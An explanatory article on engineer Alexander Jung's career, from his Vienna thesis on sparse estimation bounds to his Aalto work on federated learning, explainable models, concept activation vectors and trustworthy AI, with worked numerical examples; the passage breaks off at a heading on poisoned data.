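# Alexander Jung: from signal processing in Vienna to machine learning at Aalto University

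## How did Jung get from signal processing in Vienna to a post at Aalto?

Alexander Jung, who often signs his name as Alex, is an Austrian engineer who works on machine learning at Aalto University in Finland. He earned his doctorate in statistical signal processing at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, and moved to Aalto in August 2015.

### Basic ideas

Statistical signal processing recovers unknown quantities from noisy measurements. A radar receiver, for instance, picks up an echo mixed with noise, and the engineer wants to know the distance to the object. The rule that turns the measurements into a guess is called an estimator. Because the noise differs each time, so does the guess, and engineers have to judge an estimator by its average behavior. Its bias is the difference between the average guess and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses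 from their own average. A bathroom scale that always reads exactly two kilos too high has a bias of two kilos and no variance. The mean squared error, the average squared distance of the guesses from the true value, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Machine learning usually starts from a dataset of examples, each with known features and a label, and the aim is to find a predictor that gives the right label for new examples. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The engineer chooses a family of candidate predictors and a measure of error, then picks the candidate with the smallest average error on the dataset. The simplest case is fitting a straight line by least squares, which a statistician would call estimating the slope and intercept. Machine learning and statistics share a good deal of mathematics, which is part of why people move between them.

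Federated learning (FL) trains models on data that sit on many devices, such as phones or hospital computers, and that their owners cannot or will not pool. Each device trains on its own data and exchanges only model updates with the others. Jung's group at Aalto later centred its FL work on generalised total variation minimisation (GTVMin), which trains one model per device while keeping the models of connected devices similar.

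Sparsity also matters for his early work. A vector, here a list of numbers, is sparse if only a few of its entries are nonzero. For example, a radio signal that reaches the receiver by three or four paths gives a sparse vector with one entry for each possible delay.

### The thesis

In his TU Wien thesis, *An RKHS Approach to Estimation with Sparsity Constraints* (May 2011), Jung asked how small an estimator's variance can be when the engineer knows in advance that the unknown vector is sparse. Franz Hlawatsch supervised the thesis, and Helmut Bölcskei was the referee.

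At the time, much of the interest in sparsity came from compressed sensing, which uses sparsity to reduce the number of measurements needed. Jung kept all the measurements and studied how much sparsity could improve accuracy. He also focused more on finding out how far a given estimator is from the best possible than on designing new ones. This requires a lower bound, a value below which no estimator's variance can fall. If an existing method is already close to the bound, there is little point in looking for a better one of the same kind.

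Estimators are "of the same kind" here if they have the same bias. Jung fixed the bias first, often at zero, and then looked for the smallest variance among all estimators with that bias. Without some restriction the problem is trivial, because an estimator that ignores the measurements and always returns the same vector has zero variance.

Suppose the unknown vector has 100 entries, of which 5 are nonzero, and the engineer measures every entry once with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. If she reports the raw measurements, her estimate is unbiased and has a total variance of 100, one unit for each entry. If she knows which five entries are nonzero, she can report those measurements and set the rest to zero, which reduces the total variance to 5. The thesis is about what she can achieve when she knows only that at most five entries are nonzero, but not which ones.

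### How an RKHS gives a bound

Jung used the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A Hilbert space is a collection of objects for which length and angle are defined, as they are for arrows in ordinary space. In an RKHS the objects are functions, and two functions that are close together in the space also have similar values at every point. A function of two arguments, called the kernel, determines the space.

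The link with estimation goes back to the statistician Emanuel Parzen in the late 1950s. Every estimator has a mean function, which gives the average guess for each possible true vector, and fixing the bias amounts to fixing this function. Parzen's approach builds a kernel out of the probability model for the measurements and one reference vector x₀, the vector at which one wants the variance to be small. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every entry, the kernel is

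R(x₁, x₂) = exp( (x₁ − x₀)ᵀ(x₂ − x₀) / σ² ).

An estimator with a given mean function γ and finite variance at x₀ exists exactly when γ belongs to the resulting RKHS. If it does, then

minimum variance at x₀ = ‖γ‖² − γ(x₀)²,

where ‖γ‖ is the length of γ in that space. So a question about every conceivable estimator turns into a question about the length of one function.

That length is often hard to compute, but it is easy to bound from below. The projection of γ onto any subspace is never longer than γ, just as an arrow's shadow on flat ground is never longer than the arrow when the light is directly overhead. Each subspace therefore gives a lower bound on the variance. Building the subspace from the kernel at x₀ and its first derivatives there gives the Cramér–Rao bound, the standard textbook bound. Jung used other subspaces to get tighter bounds.

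Without prior knowledge, γ has to take its prescribed values on all vectors with 100 entries. Sparsity reduces this set to the vectors with at most five nonzero entries. The relevant length then becomes that of the shortest function that agrees with γ on the smaller set, so it can only stay the same or fall.

### What sparsity is worth

For direct measurements like those in the example, Jung derived the minimum variance exactly. If all five nonzero entries have the same size a, the smallest total variance of any unbiased estimator is

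5 + 95 × [1 − (1 − e^(−a²))⁵].

| Size of each nonzero entry (the noise has standard deviation 1) | Smallest total variance of an unbiased estimator |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.95 |
| 1 | 90.4 |
| 1.5 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 5.06 |

When the nonzero entries are small compared with the noise, knowing that the vector is sparse hardly helps. Once they are three times the noise level, it helps nearly as much as knowing their positions. The benefit rises steeply between these levels, but the Cramér–Rao bound does not show this rise, because it drops from 100 to 5 as soon as the fifth entry differs from zero, however slightly.

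When the entries are unequal, the smallest one matters most. Jung, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2011) had already found, in *Unbiased Estimation of a Sparse Vector in White Gaussian Noise*, that when the signal is strong, the behaviour of the minimum depends only on the smallest nonzero entry. Hlawatsch and Yonina Eldar of the Technion in Haifa were co-authors of that paper. If four of the five entries are very large and the last has size 1, the minimum is still about 40. If the vector has only four nonzero entries where the engineer allowed for five, the minimum goes back to 100.

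The improvement comes from the 95 empty positions. At each one, Jung's optimal rule multiplies the raw measurement by a correction factor computed from the measurements at the five positions expected to hold the nonzero entries. If all five entries are large, the factor is usually close to zero and damps the noise. If any of the five is actually zero, the factor averages exactly one. This keeps the rule unbiased, because the engineer allows at most five nonzero entries. If one of them is at a supposedly empty position, at least one of the five expected entries must be zero, so the estimate is still correct on average.

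The rule has to be tuned to a reference vector, but the true vector is what the engineer is trying to find. The figures in the table are so many limits at particular vectors, and no single method attains all of them. Jung and colleagues proved that sparsity raises the number of unbiased estimators with bounded error from one, the raw measurements, to infinitely many, none of which has the smallest variance at every vector. They also pointed out that biased estimators can have a smaller mean squared error than any unbiased one, and in their simulations unbiased estimation did poorly when the signal was weak. The figures for unbiased estimators are therefore of limited use to a practitioner, though the thesis also gives bounds for estimators with other prescribed biases.

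### Two negative results

Jung proved that no unbiased estimator of the positions of a sparse vector's nonzero entries has finite variance. More exactly, if each possible set of positions is given its own number, no estimator of that number is unbiased for all sparse vectors and has finite variance at any of them. One therefore cannot split the problem in two by first using such an estimator to find the positions and then estimating the values there. In this model, the mean of a finite-variance estimator must vary continuously with the vector, but the set of positions changes abruptly. If a vector's only nonzero entry shrinks towards zero, the set contains one position until the entry reaches zero, and then it is empty.

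Finding the positions may still be possible in practice. Jung noted that other researchers had obtained positive results by assuming that the number of nonzero entries is known exactly and that each of them exceeds some threshold. Those assumptions rule out the shrinking entry.

Real signals are seldom exactly sparse, and more often have a few large entries and many small ones. Jung's other, more surprising negative result is that admitting such nearly sparse vectors removes the benefit of sparsity entirely. If the set of permitted vectors contains a full-dimensional ball, however small, the minimum variance is the same as with no sparsity at all, which is again 100 in the example. The functions in this RKHS behave like power series, so one that is known on a small ball is known everywhere, and there is no longer a shorter function to choose.

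The theorem depends heavily on holding the bias fixed over the whole set. An estimator that sets all small measurements to zero has a different bias and can still reduce the mean squared error on nearly sparse signals. So the result is more informative about the accuracy lost by requiring unbiasedness than about whether approximate sparsity is useful.

### Bounds beside working algorithms

Jung also compared the bounds with the performance of methods that engineers use. In one simulation he took 128 noisy samples of a signal made up of at most four out of sixteen sine and cosine waves, with frequencies too close together for ordinary Fourier analysis to separate. He used orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks out components one at a time. At signal-to-noise ratios above 20 decibels, the algorithm nearly always found the right components, so its variance quickly approached 4.19,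 the variance of an estimator given the right components in advance. Below 20 decibels its variance was well above the bounds, but the simulation cannot show whether a better estimator with the same bias exists there or the bounds are just too low.

In a later chapter of the thesis, Jung studied a different problem, in which the sparse vector determines the covariance matrix of a random signal (the variances of its components and the correlations between them). One application is a radio that detects which frequencies are in use before it transmits. In the special case he analyzed in most detail, the bounds approached their strong-signal level polynomially as the signal grew, more slowly than the exponential approach he had found for direct measurements. He took this to suggest that sparsity helps less with covariances.

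### From the doctorate to Aalto

Jung received his Diplom-Ingenieur degree, roughly a master's in engineering, in 2008. In May 2011, the month on the title page of the thesis, he won a best student paper award at ICASSP, a large signal processing conference held in Prague that year. Aalto mentions the award but doesn't name the winning paper.

Sources differ on whether the doctorate dates from 2011 or 2012. Aalto University's *Alex Jung appointed Assistant Professor in Machine Learning* gives 2011, which matches the date on the thesis. His staff profile, Aalto University's *Alex Jung*, lists a "Promotio Sub Auspiciis Res Publicae" in June 2012 and describes it as the highest academic distinction in Austria. This is a doctorate under the auspices of the federal president, and it requires top results in the upper years of secondary school, the school-leaving examination, the university degrees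 and the doctoral thesis. The ceremony took place thirteen months after the date on the thesis, which probably explains why the sources differ.

According to Aalto University's appointment notice, Jung then spent six months as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, where Bölcskei is a professor, and became a non-tenure-track assistant professor at TU Wien in 2013. He visited the University of Edinburgh in 2013 and the University of Michigan in 2014.

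During these years his subject moved towards machine learning through two problems that grew out of his thesis. The first was graphical model selection. In a graphical model, each variable is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their variables remain related once all the others are known. Selecting the model means working out from data which edges are there. For Gaussian data, missing edges correspond to zeros in the inverse covariance matrix, so a graph with few edges is again a case of sparsity. Jung studied this problem for time series, in one line of work with Reinhard Heckel, Bölcskei and Hlawatsch, and in another with Gabor Hannak and Norbert Görtz.

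The second problem is dictionary learning, on which he worked with Eldar and Görtz. Many signals are sparse only when written as combinations of suitable building blocks, and the collection of blocks is called a dictionary. Jung took the dictionary as given in his thesis, whereas dictionary learning involves finding it from examples of the signals.

He was still studying the best achievable performance, but the task was now to infer a model's structure from a dataset, which is close to machine learning. Aalto University credited him and his collaborators with finding both fundamental limits and efficient algorithms for the two problems, and suggested using the work to detect fraud in online auctions and to study how genes interact in particular diseases.

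Aalto appointed Jung assistant professor in its computer science department for five years from 1 August 2015. The appointment notice describes his research as sparse models and machine learning for big data, particularly the trade-off between how well a method learns and how much computation and communication it needs. It also mentions distributed processing of network data, such as data from social networks or wireless sensors.

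## What does his group at Aalto study, and how do its methods work?

Jung's group at Aalto, "Machine Learning for Big Data", works mainly on FL and on explaining the predictions of machine learning models.

### Small datasets that resemble each other

Jung's usual example is a network of weather stations, where each station needs a model that predicts the day's highest temperature from recent readings. A month of readings from one station is not much to train on. All the stations together have plenty of data, but the weather in Lapland differs from that on the south coast, and a single model may suit neither. Phones and wearable sensors pose the same problem. Ideally, each device's model would also use information from similar devices, but usually nobody knows in advance exactly which devices are similar.

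Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, a textbook from Springer, describes such a system as an FL network. This is a graph with one node for each device. Every device i has its own dataset, a model with parameters wᵢ, and a loss function Lᵢ that measures how badly those parameters fit the local data. An edge joins two devices that can exchange messages and have statistically similar data, and the weight Aᵢⱼ of the edge expresses how similar they are. GTVMin then chooses the parameters of all devices together so as to minimise

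Σ Lᵢ(wᵢ) + α Σ Aᵢⱼ φ(wᵢ − wⱼ).

The first sum runs over the devices and the second over the edges. φ measures the difference between two models, and α sets how much such differences matter compared with fitting the local data. This is still ERM, with a penalty added to the average error.

### Two devices, then four

Suppose two devices each have to estimate a single number, and their own data give estimates of 10 and 14. The losses are (w₁ − 10)² and (w₂ − 14)², and the edge between the devices has weight 1. If φ is the squared difference and α = 1, the estimates become 11.33 and 12.67. A larger α brings them closer, but the gap is 4/(1 + 2α), which never reaches zero.

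If φ is the absolute difference, the answers at α = 1 are 10.5 and 13.5. The gap is now 4 − α, so at α = 4 both answers are exactly 12, and they stay there for any larger α. The absolute penalty pulls equally hard until the answers meet, while the squared penalty's pull weakens as they get closer.

For models with several parameters, the length of the difference vector replaces the absolute difference, and GTVMin with this penalty is the network Lasso. In *Networked Federated Learning*, SarcheshmehPour, Tian and colleagues (2021) credit both penalties to earlier work, the network Lasso to David Hallac, Jure Leskovec and Stephen Boyd, and the squared penalty to the FL method MOCHA. Jung co-authored this preprint, which became the 2023 journal article *Clustered Federated Learning via Generalized Total Variation Minimization*. The paper contributes a common formulation, an algorithm for it,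 and a theorem about when it works.

With four devices in a chain, each joined to the next by an edge of weight 1, clusters appear:

| | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by its own data | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Squared penalty, α = 4 | 13.67 | 14.59 | 16.41 | 17.33 |
| Network Lasso, α = 4 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

The squared penalty turns the jump between the second and third devices into a ramp. The network Lasso keeps the jump and removes the small differences on either side of it. The differences between neighbours across the three edges are then 0, 8 and 0, which makes them sparse, like the entries of the signals in Jung's thesis.

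Different choices of α and φ give familiar kinds of FL. At α = 0, every device trains alone. Under the network Lasso, a large enough α gives every device in a connected network the same model, which is single-model FL. In the chain, this happens at α = 20, where all four answers are 15.5. Intermediate values of α give clustered FL, with one model for each group of devices. The squared penalty gives personalised FL, in which every device keeps its own model, shifted towards those of its neighbours.

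### How the devices find the solution

SarcheshmehPour and colleagues use a known optimisation method that adds a second set of unknowns, called flows, to the edges. In each round, every device shifts its parameters according to the flows on its edges, then retrains on its own data with a penalty for moving far from the shifted values. The algorithm then updates the flow on each edge according to the remaining difference between the two models it connects. Under the network Lasso, the algorithm caps each flow at α times the weight of its edge.

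In the solution, two neighbouring models can differ only if the flow between them has reached its limit. In the chain, the limit is 4 and the flows are 3, 4 and 3, so only the middle edge connects models that differ. The devices exchange parameters and flows but no raw data. The work in each round grows in proportion to the number of edges, so sparse graphs require less work.

### When the clusters come out right

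The main theorem of SarcheshmehPour and colleagues compares GTVMin with an ideal that is out of reach in practice, in which the engineer knows the clusters and trains one model on the pooled data of each. If every cluster is well connected, all devices in a cluster get the same parameters, and these differ from the ideal ones by at most

2α × (total weight of the edges leaving the cluster) / κ,

where κ measures how sharply the cluster's combined loss rises around its minimum. Being well connected means, roughly, that the edges inside the cluster outweigh those leaving it, with a margin for disagreement between the members' data. The margin shrinks as α grows.

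In the chain, the condition holds for every α above 2, the value at which the answers within each pair merge. At α = 4 the bound is 2. The ideal answers are 10.5 and 20.5, and the actual ones are off by 1. So α has to be large enough to unite a cluster, but raising it further allows more error. The theorem also does not guarantee that different clusters get different models, and at α = 20 the clusters in the chain get the same one.

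The proof requires convex, smooth losses and a penalty that is a norm, such as the length of the difference vector. This excludes deep neural networks and the squared penalty, which Jung's textbook mainly uses because simple gradient methods can handle it. For the squared penalty, Jung uses an inequality from graph theory, which states that the total penalty is at least λ₂ times the sum of the models' squared distances from their average. The number λ₂ is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and tends to rise as the graph gains edges. In a well-connected network, the penalty can be small only if the models are close together. In *Analysis of Total Variation Minimization for Clustered Federated Learning*, Jung (2024) also derived a bound on how far GTVMin solutions can be from the average of their cluster.

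### Experiments

In one experiment, SarcheshmehPour and colleagues generated data for two clusters of 100 devices each. Each device had only 10 examples, too few to learn its 100 parameters alone, but the task is feasible if a cluster pools its 1,000 examples. Their method learned the parameters with a mean squared error of 0.0000142, compared with 2.86 for FedAvg, the standard method for training a single shared model, and 2.82 for IFCA, which looks for clusters without a graph.

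GTVMin had an advantage in this comparison because it received a graph that nearly reveals the clusters. Two devices had a 50% chance of an edge if they were in the same cluster and a 1% chance if they were not. A single model halfway between the two true ones would have an expected error of about 3.1 in this set-up, so IFCA probably failed to separate the clusters at all. The experiment is good evidence that GTVMin can exploit an informative graph, but provides little evidence of how it compares with IFCA without such a graph.

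The weather experiment, which is closer to practice, used 28 days of data from each of 203 Finnish stations. The models predicted a day's maximum temperature from that day's minimum and the previous day's maximum. Edges joined stations whose readings had similar averages and covariances. With α = 0.5, the mean squared error on held-out days was 5.16, compared with 6.59 when each station's model was trained alone. These correspond to typical errors of about 2.3 and 2.6 degrees. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because SarcheshmehPour and colleagues chose α using the same held-out error they report. They also give no figure for a single model trained on all stations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right neighbours and how much from having more data.

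They also trained small neural networks on handwritten digits, with 20 devices holding zeros and ones and 20 holding twos and threes. GTVMin reached higher accuracy than IFCA and another personalised method, although the theorem does not cover neural networks. Jung has also worked with the researcher Roope Tervo on forecasting power outages caused by storms.

### Devices with different kinds of model

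Subtracting one set of parameters from another makes sense only if both models have the same form. A decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes/no tests, has no parameters to subtract from a linear model's. Jung, Abdurakhmanova and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Federated Learning over Networks*, therefore compare the models' predictions. All devices receive the same unlabelled test points, and the penalty on an edge depends on how much the two models' predictions for those points differ.

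In their algorithm, FedRelax, each device sends its neighbours its predictions for the test points. The neighbours add these points to their own training data, with the predictions as labels, and retrain. An edge with a larger weight gives the added examples more influence. Devices can use any model that ordinary software can train in this way, so one can use a decision tree and another a neural network.

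However, someone has to supply suitable test points. Two models can agree on all of them and still differ elsewhere, for instance if the points are all summer days and the task includes winter. Jung and colleagues don't analyze the method statistically in their paper, so the method has no counterpart to the clustering theorem.

### What the engineer still has to supply

The textbook's algorithms accept many kinds of model, but its analysis centres on linear ones. Jung acknowledges that this limits the analysis to applications where linear models are a good approximation. It can still apply to deep networks, because their last layer is often a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. If the earlier layers are also being trained, however, the problem is no longer linear.

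The graph is the bigger limitation, because all the methods depend on it and someone has to choose it. If 10 and 14 in the first example are the correct answers for two devices with different tasks, the edge between them only does harm, and at α = 4 the network Lasso makes both answers wrong by 2. An engineer can choose edges by geographical distance, by comparing the datasets statistically, or by testing whether pooling two datasets improves the models. The last two options need some access to the data or to summaries of them, which may be awkward in a system meant to keep data local.

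Edges in an FL network also have no direction. A new station with a week of readings should learn much more from an old one with ten years of readings than the old one learns from it. But if both use average losses, as in Jung's basic set-up, the edge pulls each model toward the other about equally. Jung notes that directed edges might suit some applications better, but leaves them out of the book.

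### Explanations for a particular person

The group's work on explanations starts from the user. As *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024) points out, a linear model that predicts a disease from several measurements may be explainable to a medical expert but not to a schoolchild. So a measure of explainability has to take the user into account.

In a 2020 paper, Jung and Pedro Nardelli proposed scoring an explanation by how much it reduces a particular user's uncertainty about the prediction. On his website, Jung describes the measure as the reduction in the conditional entropy of the prediction, given a summary that the user associates with each data point. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for an outcome that is certain.

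Suppose a model accepts or rejects loan applications. An applicant thinks, from what she knows about her own case, that both outcomes are equally likely, so her uncertainty is 1 bit. If an explanation makes her 90% sure of the outcome, and she is right nine times in ten when she is that sure, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the explanation scores 0.53. A loan officer who was already 90% sure can gain at most 0.47 bits from any explanation, so the same explanation can score differently for different people. The method computes the score from only a sample of data points with the model's predictions and the user's summaries, so it works with any kind of model.

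Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, a paper with Jung as co-author that reached its journal version in 2024, build the idea into training. Their method picks the model h that minimises

average loss of h + λ × Ĥ(h | u).

Here u is the user signal, something that the user notices about or feels towards a data point, and Ĥ is an estimate of how uncertain the prediction remains for someone who knows u. The number λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for predictability. For linear regression the method becomes least squares with a second squared error,

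Σ [ (y − wᵀx)² + λ (wᵀx − c·u)² ],

minimised over the parameters w and the number c. The extra term draws the predictions towards a multiple of the user's signal.

### Does predictability amount to understanding?

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two datasets, neither of which included signals from actual users. In the first, a linear model predicted the day's maximum temperature at Nuuksio, near Helsinki, from the minimum, and the user signal was the true maximum with a disturbance added. As they relaxed the demand for explainability, the error fell until it matched that of ordinary regression. Their formulas already imply this result, so the experiment mostly confirms that the method works as designed.

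In the second, decision trees sorted tweets into appropriate and inappropriate ones. The user signal was whether a tweet contained any of the five words most frequent in the inappropriate tweets. The tree checked for these words first, then applied at most two further tests. It was right on 92.9% of the test tweets, but Zhang and colleagues report no ordinary tree for comparison, so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost to explainability. They describe the limit of two further tests as a cap of 2 bits on the user's uncertainty. The uncertainty of a yes/no prediction can never exceed 1 bit, so any tree would meet this cap. In effect they trained a short tree, which may be easier to follow, but they did not measure whether anyone could predict its answers.

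A more basic weakness of the measure is that a model giving the same answer to everything is perfectly predictable. In the regression formula, a very large λ leads to such a model, since setting w and c to zero removes the second term. If the user's intuition is wrong, the method pulls the model towards the mistake. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a poor user signal can reduce accuracy. They claim only to capture important aspects of explainability, which they say has no generally accepted definition.

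Someone who understands a model should be able to anticipate many of its predictions, so predictability is a sensible test of understanding. But a person can pass this test without understanding the model. The loan applicant may learn that the model rejects nearly everyone from her district and predict its decisions very well, without knowing whether it uses her address, her income or something correlated with them.

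### Looking for concepts inside a network

Recent papers from the group address that other question, what a model relies on, by studying concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst feeds it photographs of striped things and random photographs, and records the activity in one of its layers. A linear classifier then separates the activity for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane, pointing towards the striped side. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in this direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

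Because the vector depends on which photographs the analyst collected, it is an estimator with a mean and a variance, like the estimators in Jung's thesis. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived the mean and variance for two popular ways of computing it, PatternCAV and FastCAV. The two methods give vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length, by a factor of two when the sets of photographs are equally large. They also warned that the vector can depend strongly on the random photographs, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily, and showed that deliberately manipulating the vector can raise or lower the scores of chosen classes.

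*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a concept has almost no influence. Each photograph is counted as a yes or a no, so tiny errors in the vector can then determine the answer. More data make the vector more accurate, but for a truly neutral concept the answer remains random. The usual remedy is to split the examples into batches, compute a vector from each and average the results. α-TCAV instead computes one vector from all the examples and replaces the yes or no with a smoothly varying score, which is near one half when the influence is near zero.

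Under their assumption of Gaussian errors, the variance of the score for one photograph and a neutral concept is as follows:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| One yes/no vote | 0.25 |
| Average of five yes/no votes, each from a fifth of the examples | 0.05 |
| Smooth vote with the same mean as that average | 0.032 |
| Smooth vote set to give a probability | 0.083 |

The third method reduces the variance of the second by about a third and needs only one vector. The fourth is easier to interpret, because its score is the probability that the concept has a positive influence, given the data and no prior leaning either way. But both smooth votes become steeper as the number of examples grows, so none of these variances falls with more data. For a neutral concept, the fourth score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will exceed 0.9 one time in ten.

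## What does Jung mean by trustworthy AI, and how would he build it?

Jung takes his definition of trustworthy AI from guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements, one of which, transparency, includes explainability. Jung and Diana Pfau, a colleague in Aalto's computer science department, went through all seven in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 preprint that became an IEEE journal article in 2025. They argue that designers of ERM methods have so far put accuracy before trustworthiness. They think engineers can change this through three choices they have to make anyway: the training data, the family of models and the loss function.

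### The harms behind the argument

Pfau and Jung open the preprint with five cases. Recommender systems on social media can amplify divisive content, and there is evidence that people have exploited this to influence elections. Cars on autopilot have crashed after failing to detect obstacles such as emergency vehicles. The British firm Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data without explicit permission, built psychological profiles and aimed political advertisements at individuals. COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, disproportionately rated African-American and female defendants as high-risk, according to research they cite. Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to identify Uyghurs, a Muslim minority.

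The journal version of *Engineering Trustworthy AI* drops Cambridge Analytica and adds ProKid, a system Dutch police used to try to predict which young people would commit crimes. Pfau and Jung object that such predictions conflict with the presumption of innocence, and that police attention to a child could make the prediction come true.

In the preprint they also claim that older law is inadequate for internet-scale AI. Consumer protection law already applies to a smartphone app that uses AI, but it traditionally deals with harm to individuals, such as the app's effect on one child's mental health, while a recommender system can harm a whole democracy. The argument is plausible for recommenders, whose effect on each user may be too small for anyone to sue over. It is weaker for the other cases, because crash victims and defendants are identifiable individuals, and Cambridge Analytica, by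 Pfau and Jung's own account, broke data protection rules that already existed.

The descriptions of two of Jung's research projects, MATHFUL (2024 to 2028) and TRUST-FELT (begun in 2024), mention a graver harm. The entries in Finland's public research database, Research.fi's *A Mathematical Theory of Trustworthy Federated Learning* and Research.fi's *A Mathematical Theory of Federated Learning (TRUST-FELT)*, both promise more human-centric FL research. Both also mention growing evidence that FL systems can do harm, "such as boosting addictive user behavior or even genocide", but neither gives an example. In his textbook, Jung links genocide to personalised recommender systems that manipulate people's emotions on a large scale. The danger there comes from personalisation, which is also the purpose of his own methods.

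### Seven requirements and three choices

| Requirement | One of Pfau and Jung's proposals |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Do not train models to predict users' psychological traits |
| Technical robustness and safety | Use a loss function that limits the influence of outliers |
| Privacy and data governance | Add noise, so that the output reveals little about any one person |
| Transparency | Add the user's own guesses to the training data |
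| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Give more weight to errors on under-represented groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Choose methods that need less electricity and cooling water |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors review the system |

The guidelines are not binding, though Pfau and Jung trace them to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act discusses the seven requirements in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Another recital encourages providers of high-risk systems to adopt further requirements of this kind voluntarily. Following the guidelines is therefore not enough to comply with the Act.

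The three choices are partly interchangeable. To make a model easier for a particular user to anticipate, an engineer can ask the user to guess the labels of some test points and add these guesses to the training data. Adding a term to the loss that penalizes the model for disagreeing with the guesses has the same effect. A penalty can also have the same effect as removing some candidates from the family of models.

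### Human agency

Pfau and Jung accept that tailored recommendations are often useful, but warn that they can feed addiction and emotional manipulation. They therefore rule out training a model to predict a user's mental and psychological characteristics.

This rule would have excluded Cambridge Analytica's profiles, but a video platform could follow it and still defeat its purpose. A model trained to predict viewing time may end up recommending most heavily to people who are lonely at night, even though loneliness was never the label. In the journal version, Pfau and Jung recognise that a model can infer mental states from behaviour by accident, and they suggest penalising predictions that change with the user's mental state. To compute the penalty, however, an engineer would need some data on mental states, which a cautious engineer would avoid collecting.

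For oversight, they favour simple models, such as linear models with few features and shallow decision trees. They also want a loss that users can understand, such as a count of wrong answers, which is easier for a layperson to judge than the logistic loss, a common formula based on probabilities. Engineers should keep checking the model on fresh data, because people's behaviour changes. In the journal version, they add that someone can still use a simple model to do harm, so its use still needs controls.

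### Robustness

Suppose five thermometers read 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees, and someone types the last reading as 140. The mean jumps from 12 to 37.2, but the median stays at 12. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of bad data it can tolerate before its answer can become arbitrarily wrong. It is zero for the mean and 50% for the median.

The mean is the single number that minimises the squared error over a set of values, so ERM with squared error has the same weakness. Pfau and Jung suggest the Huber loss, which equals the squared error for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones.

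A more general method is to prepare for the worst case. The engineer specifies which changes to the data are possible, then picks the model with the smallest loss after the most damaging change. Take a linear model with absolute error, and let an adversary change each feature by a total of at most η across the dataset. The method then amounts to minimising

Σ |y − wᵀx| + η Σ |wⱼ|.

Changing a feature affects a prediction only in proportion to the feature's weight wⱼ, so the second sum is the most damage the adversary can do. The same penalty is a standard way to obtain sparse weights, so it makes the model simpler as well as more robust.

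No method can achieve an error rate below ε if an adversary can replace more than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples at will. For an error rate of 10%, this limit is about 9% of the examples.

### Fairness

A job platform can delete its users' ages, but a model may be able to work them out from graduation years. Pfau and Jung discuss two formal notions of fairness. Individual fairness requires the same prediction for any two people who are sufficiently similar, by a measure that ignores the sensitive attribute. They note that this fails when other features reveal the attribute, and that a useful measure of similarity is hard to find. Group fairness requires equal expected loss in each group:

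E[L | s = group 1] = E[L | s = group 2],

where s is the sensitive attribute. To get closer to this, an engineer can penalise the difference or give errors on the smaller group more weight. Another option is to add copies of training examples with only the gender, say, changed.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, and a diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of men and 15% of women, or 6% of patients overall. A second model is wrong for 9% of each group. Ordinary ERM would select the first model, but only the second meets the group condition, and it nearly doubles the error rate for men. A third model that is wrong for 15% of each group also meets the condition, though it is worse for men than the first model and no better for women. The condition is therefore useful only if the model must also be accurate.

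### Why data on the device can still leak

In the last three chapters of his textbook, which deal with trustworthiness, Jung writes that FL systems "almost inevitably" leak some private information. Privacy is a common argument for FL because the raw data stay on the device, but the devices compute their updates from those data, so the updates contain information about the data.

Jung's example is a network of heart-rate sensors whose owners may not want employers to see their readings. Suppose a watch has recorded a single run, at 150 beats per minute, and fits one number to it by squared error, starting from 100. The first gradient, which determines the correction to the model, is 2 × (100 − 150) = −100. Anyone who sees this gradient and knows the starting value can work out the heart rate. This becomes harder with more runs and more parameters. In one exercise, Jung asks how much of a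 training set an attacker could reconstruct from the first few gradients.

An attacker can also exploit GTVMin by adding a device whose loss is always zero. Because the device has no data of its own to fit, it copies its neighbour's model, which the attacker can then examine.

Differential privacy is the standard measure of leakage. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single data point. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

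Prob{A(D) ∈ S} ≤ e^ε · Prob{A(D′) ∈ S} + δ.

Jung also explains the definition through an attacker who sees the output and tries to tell which of two datasets produced it. If δ is zero and the attacker is equally likely to mistake either dataset for the other, the error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 47.5% for ε = 0.1, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, but 27% for ε = 1 and 0.7% for ε = 5. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

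The usual way to achieve it is to add noise. Gaussian noise is sufficient if its standard deviation is at least

√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ/ε,

where Δ is the largest change that one data point can make to the output. Suppose the output is the average of 100 heart rates, each between 50 and 200, so that Δ is 1.5. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives about 14.5 beats per minute, which makes the average nearly useless. With 10,000 heart rates, 0.15 is enough. This is bad news for FL, where each device has little data and may have to add noise to its own updates. Devices also share updates many times, and every extra round calls for more noise.

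### Poisoned data

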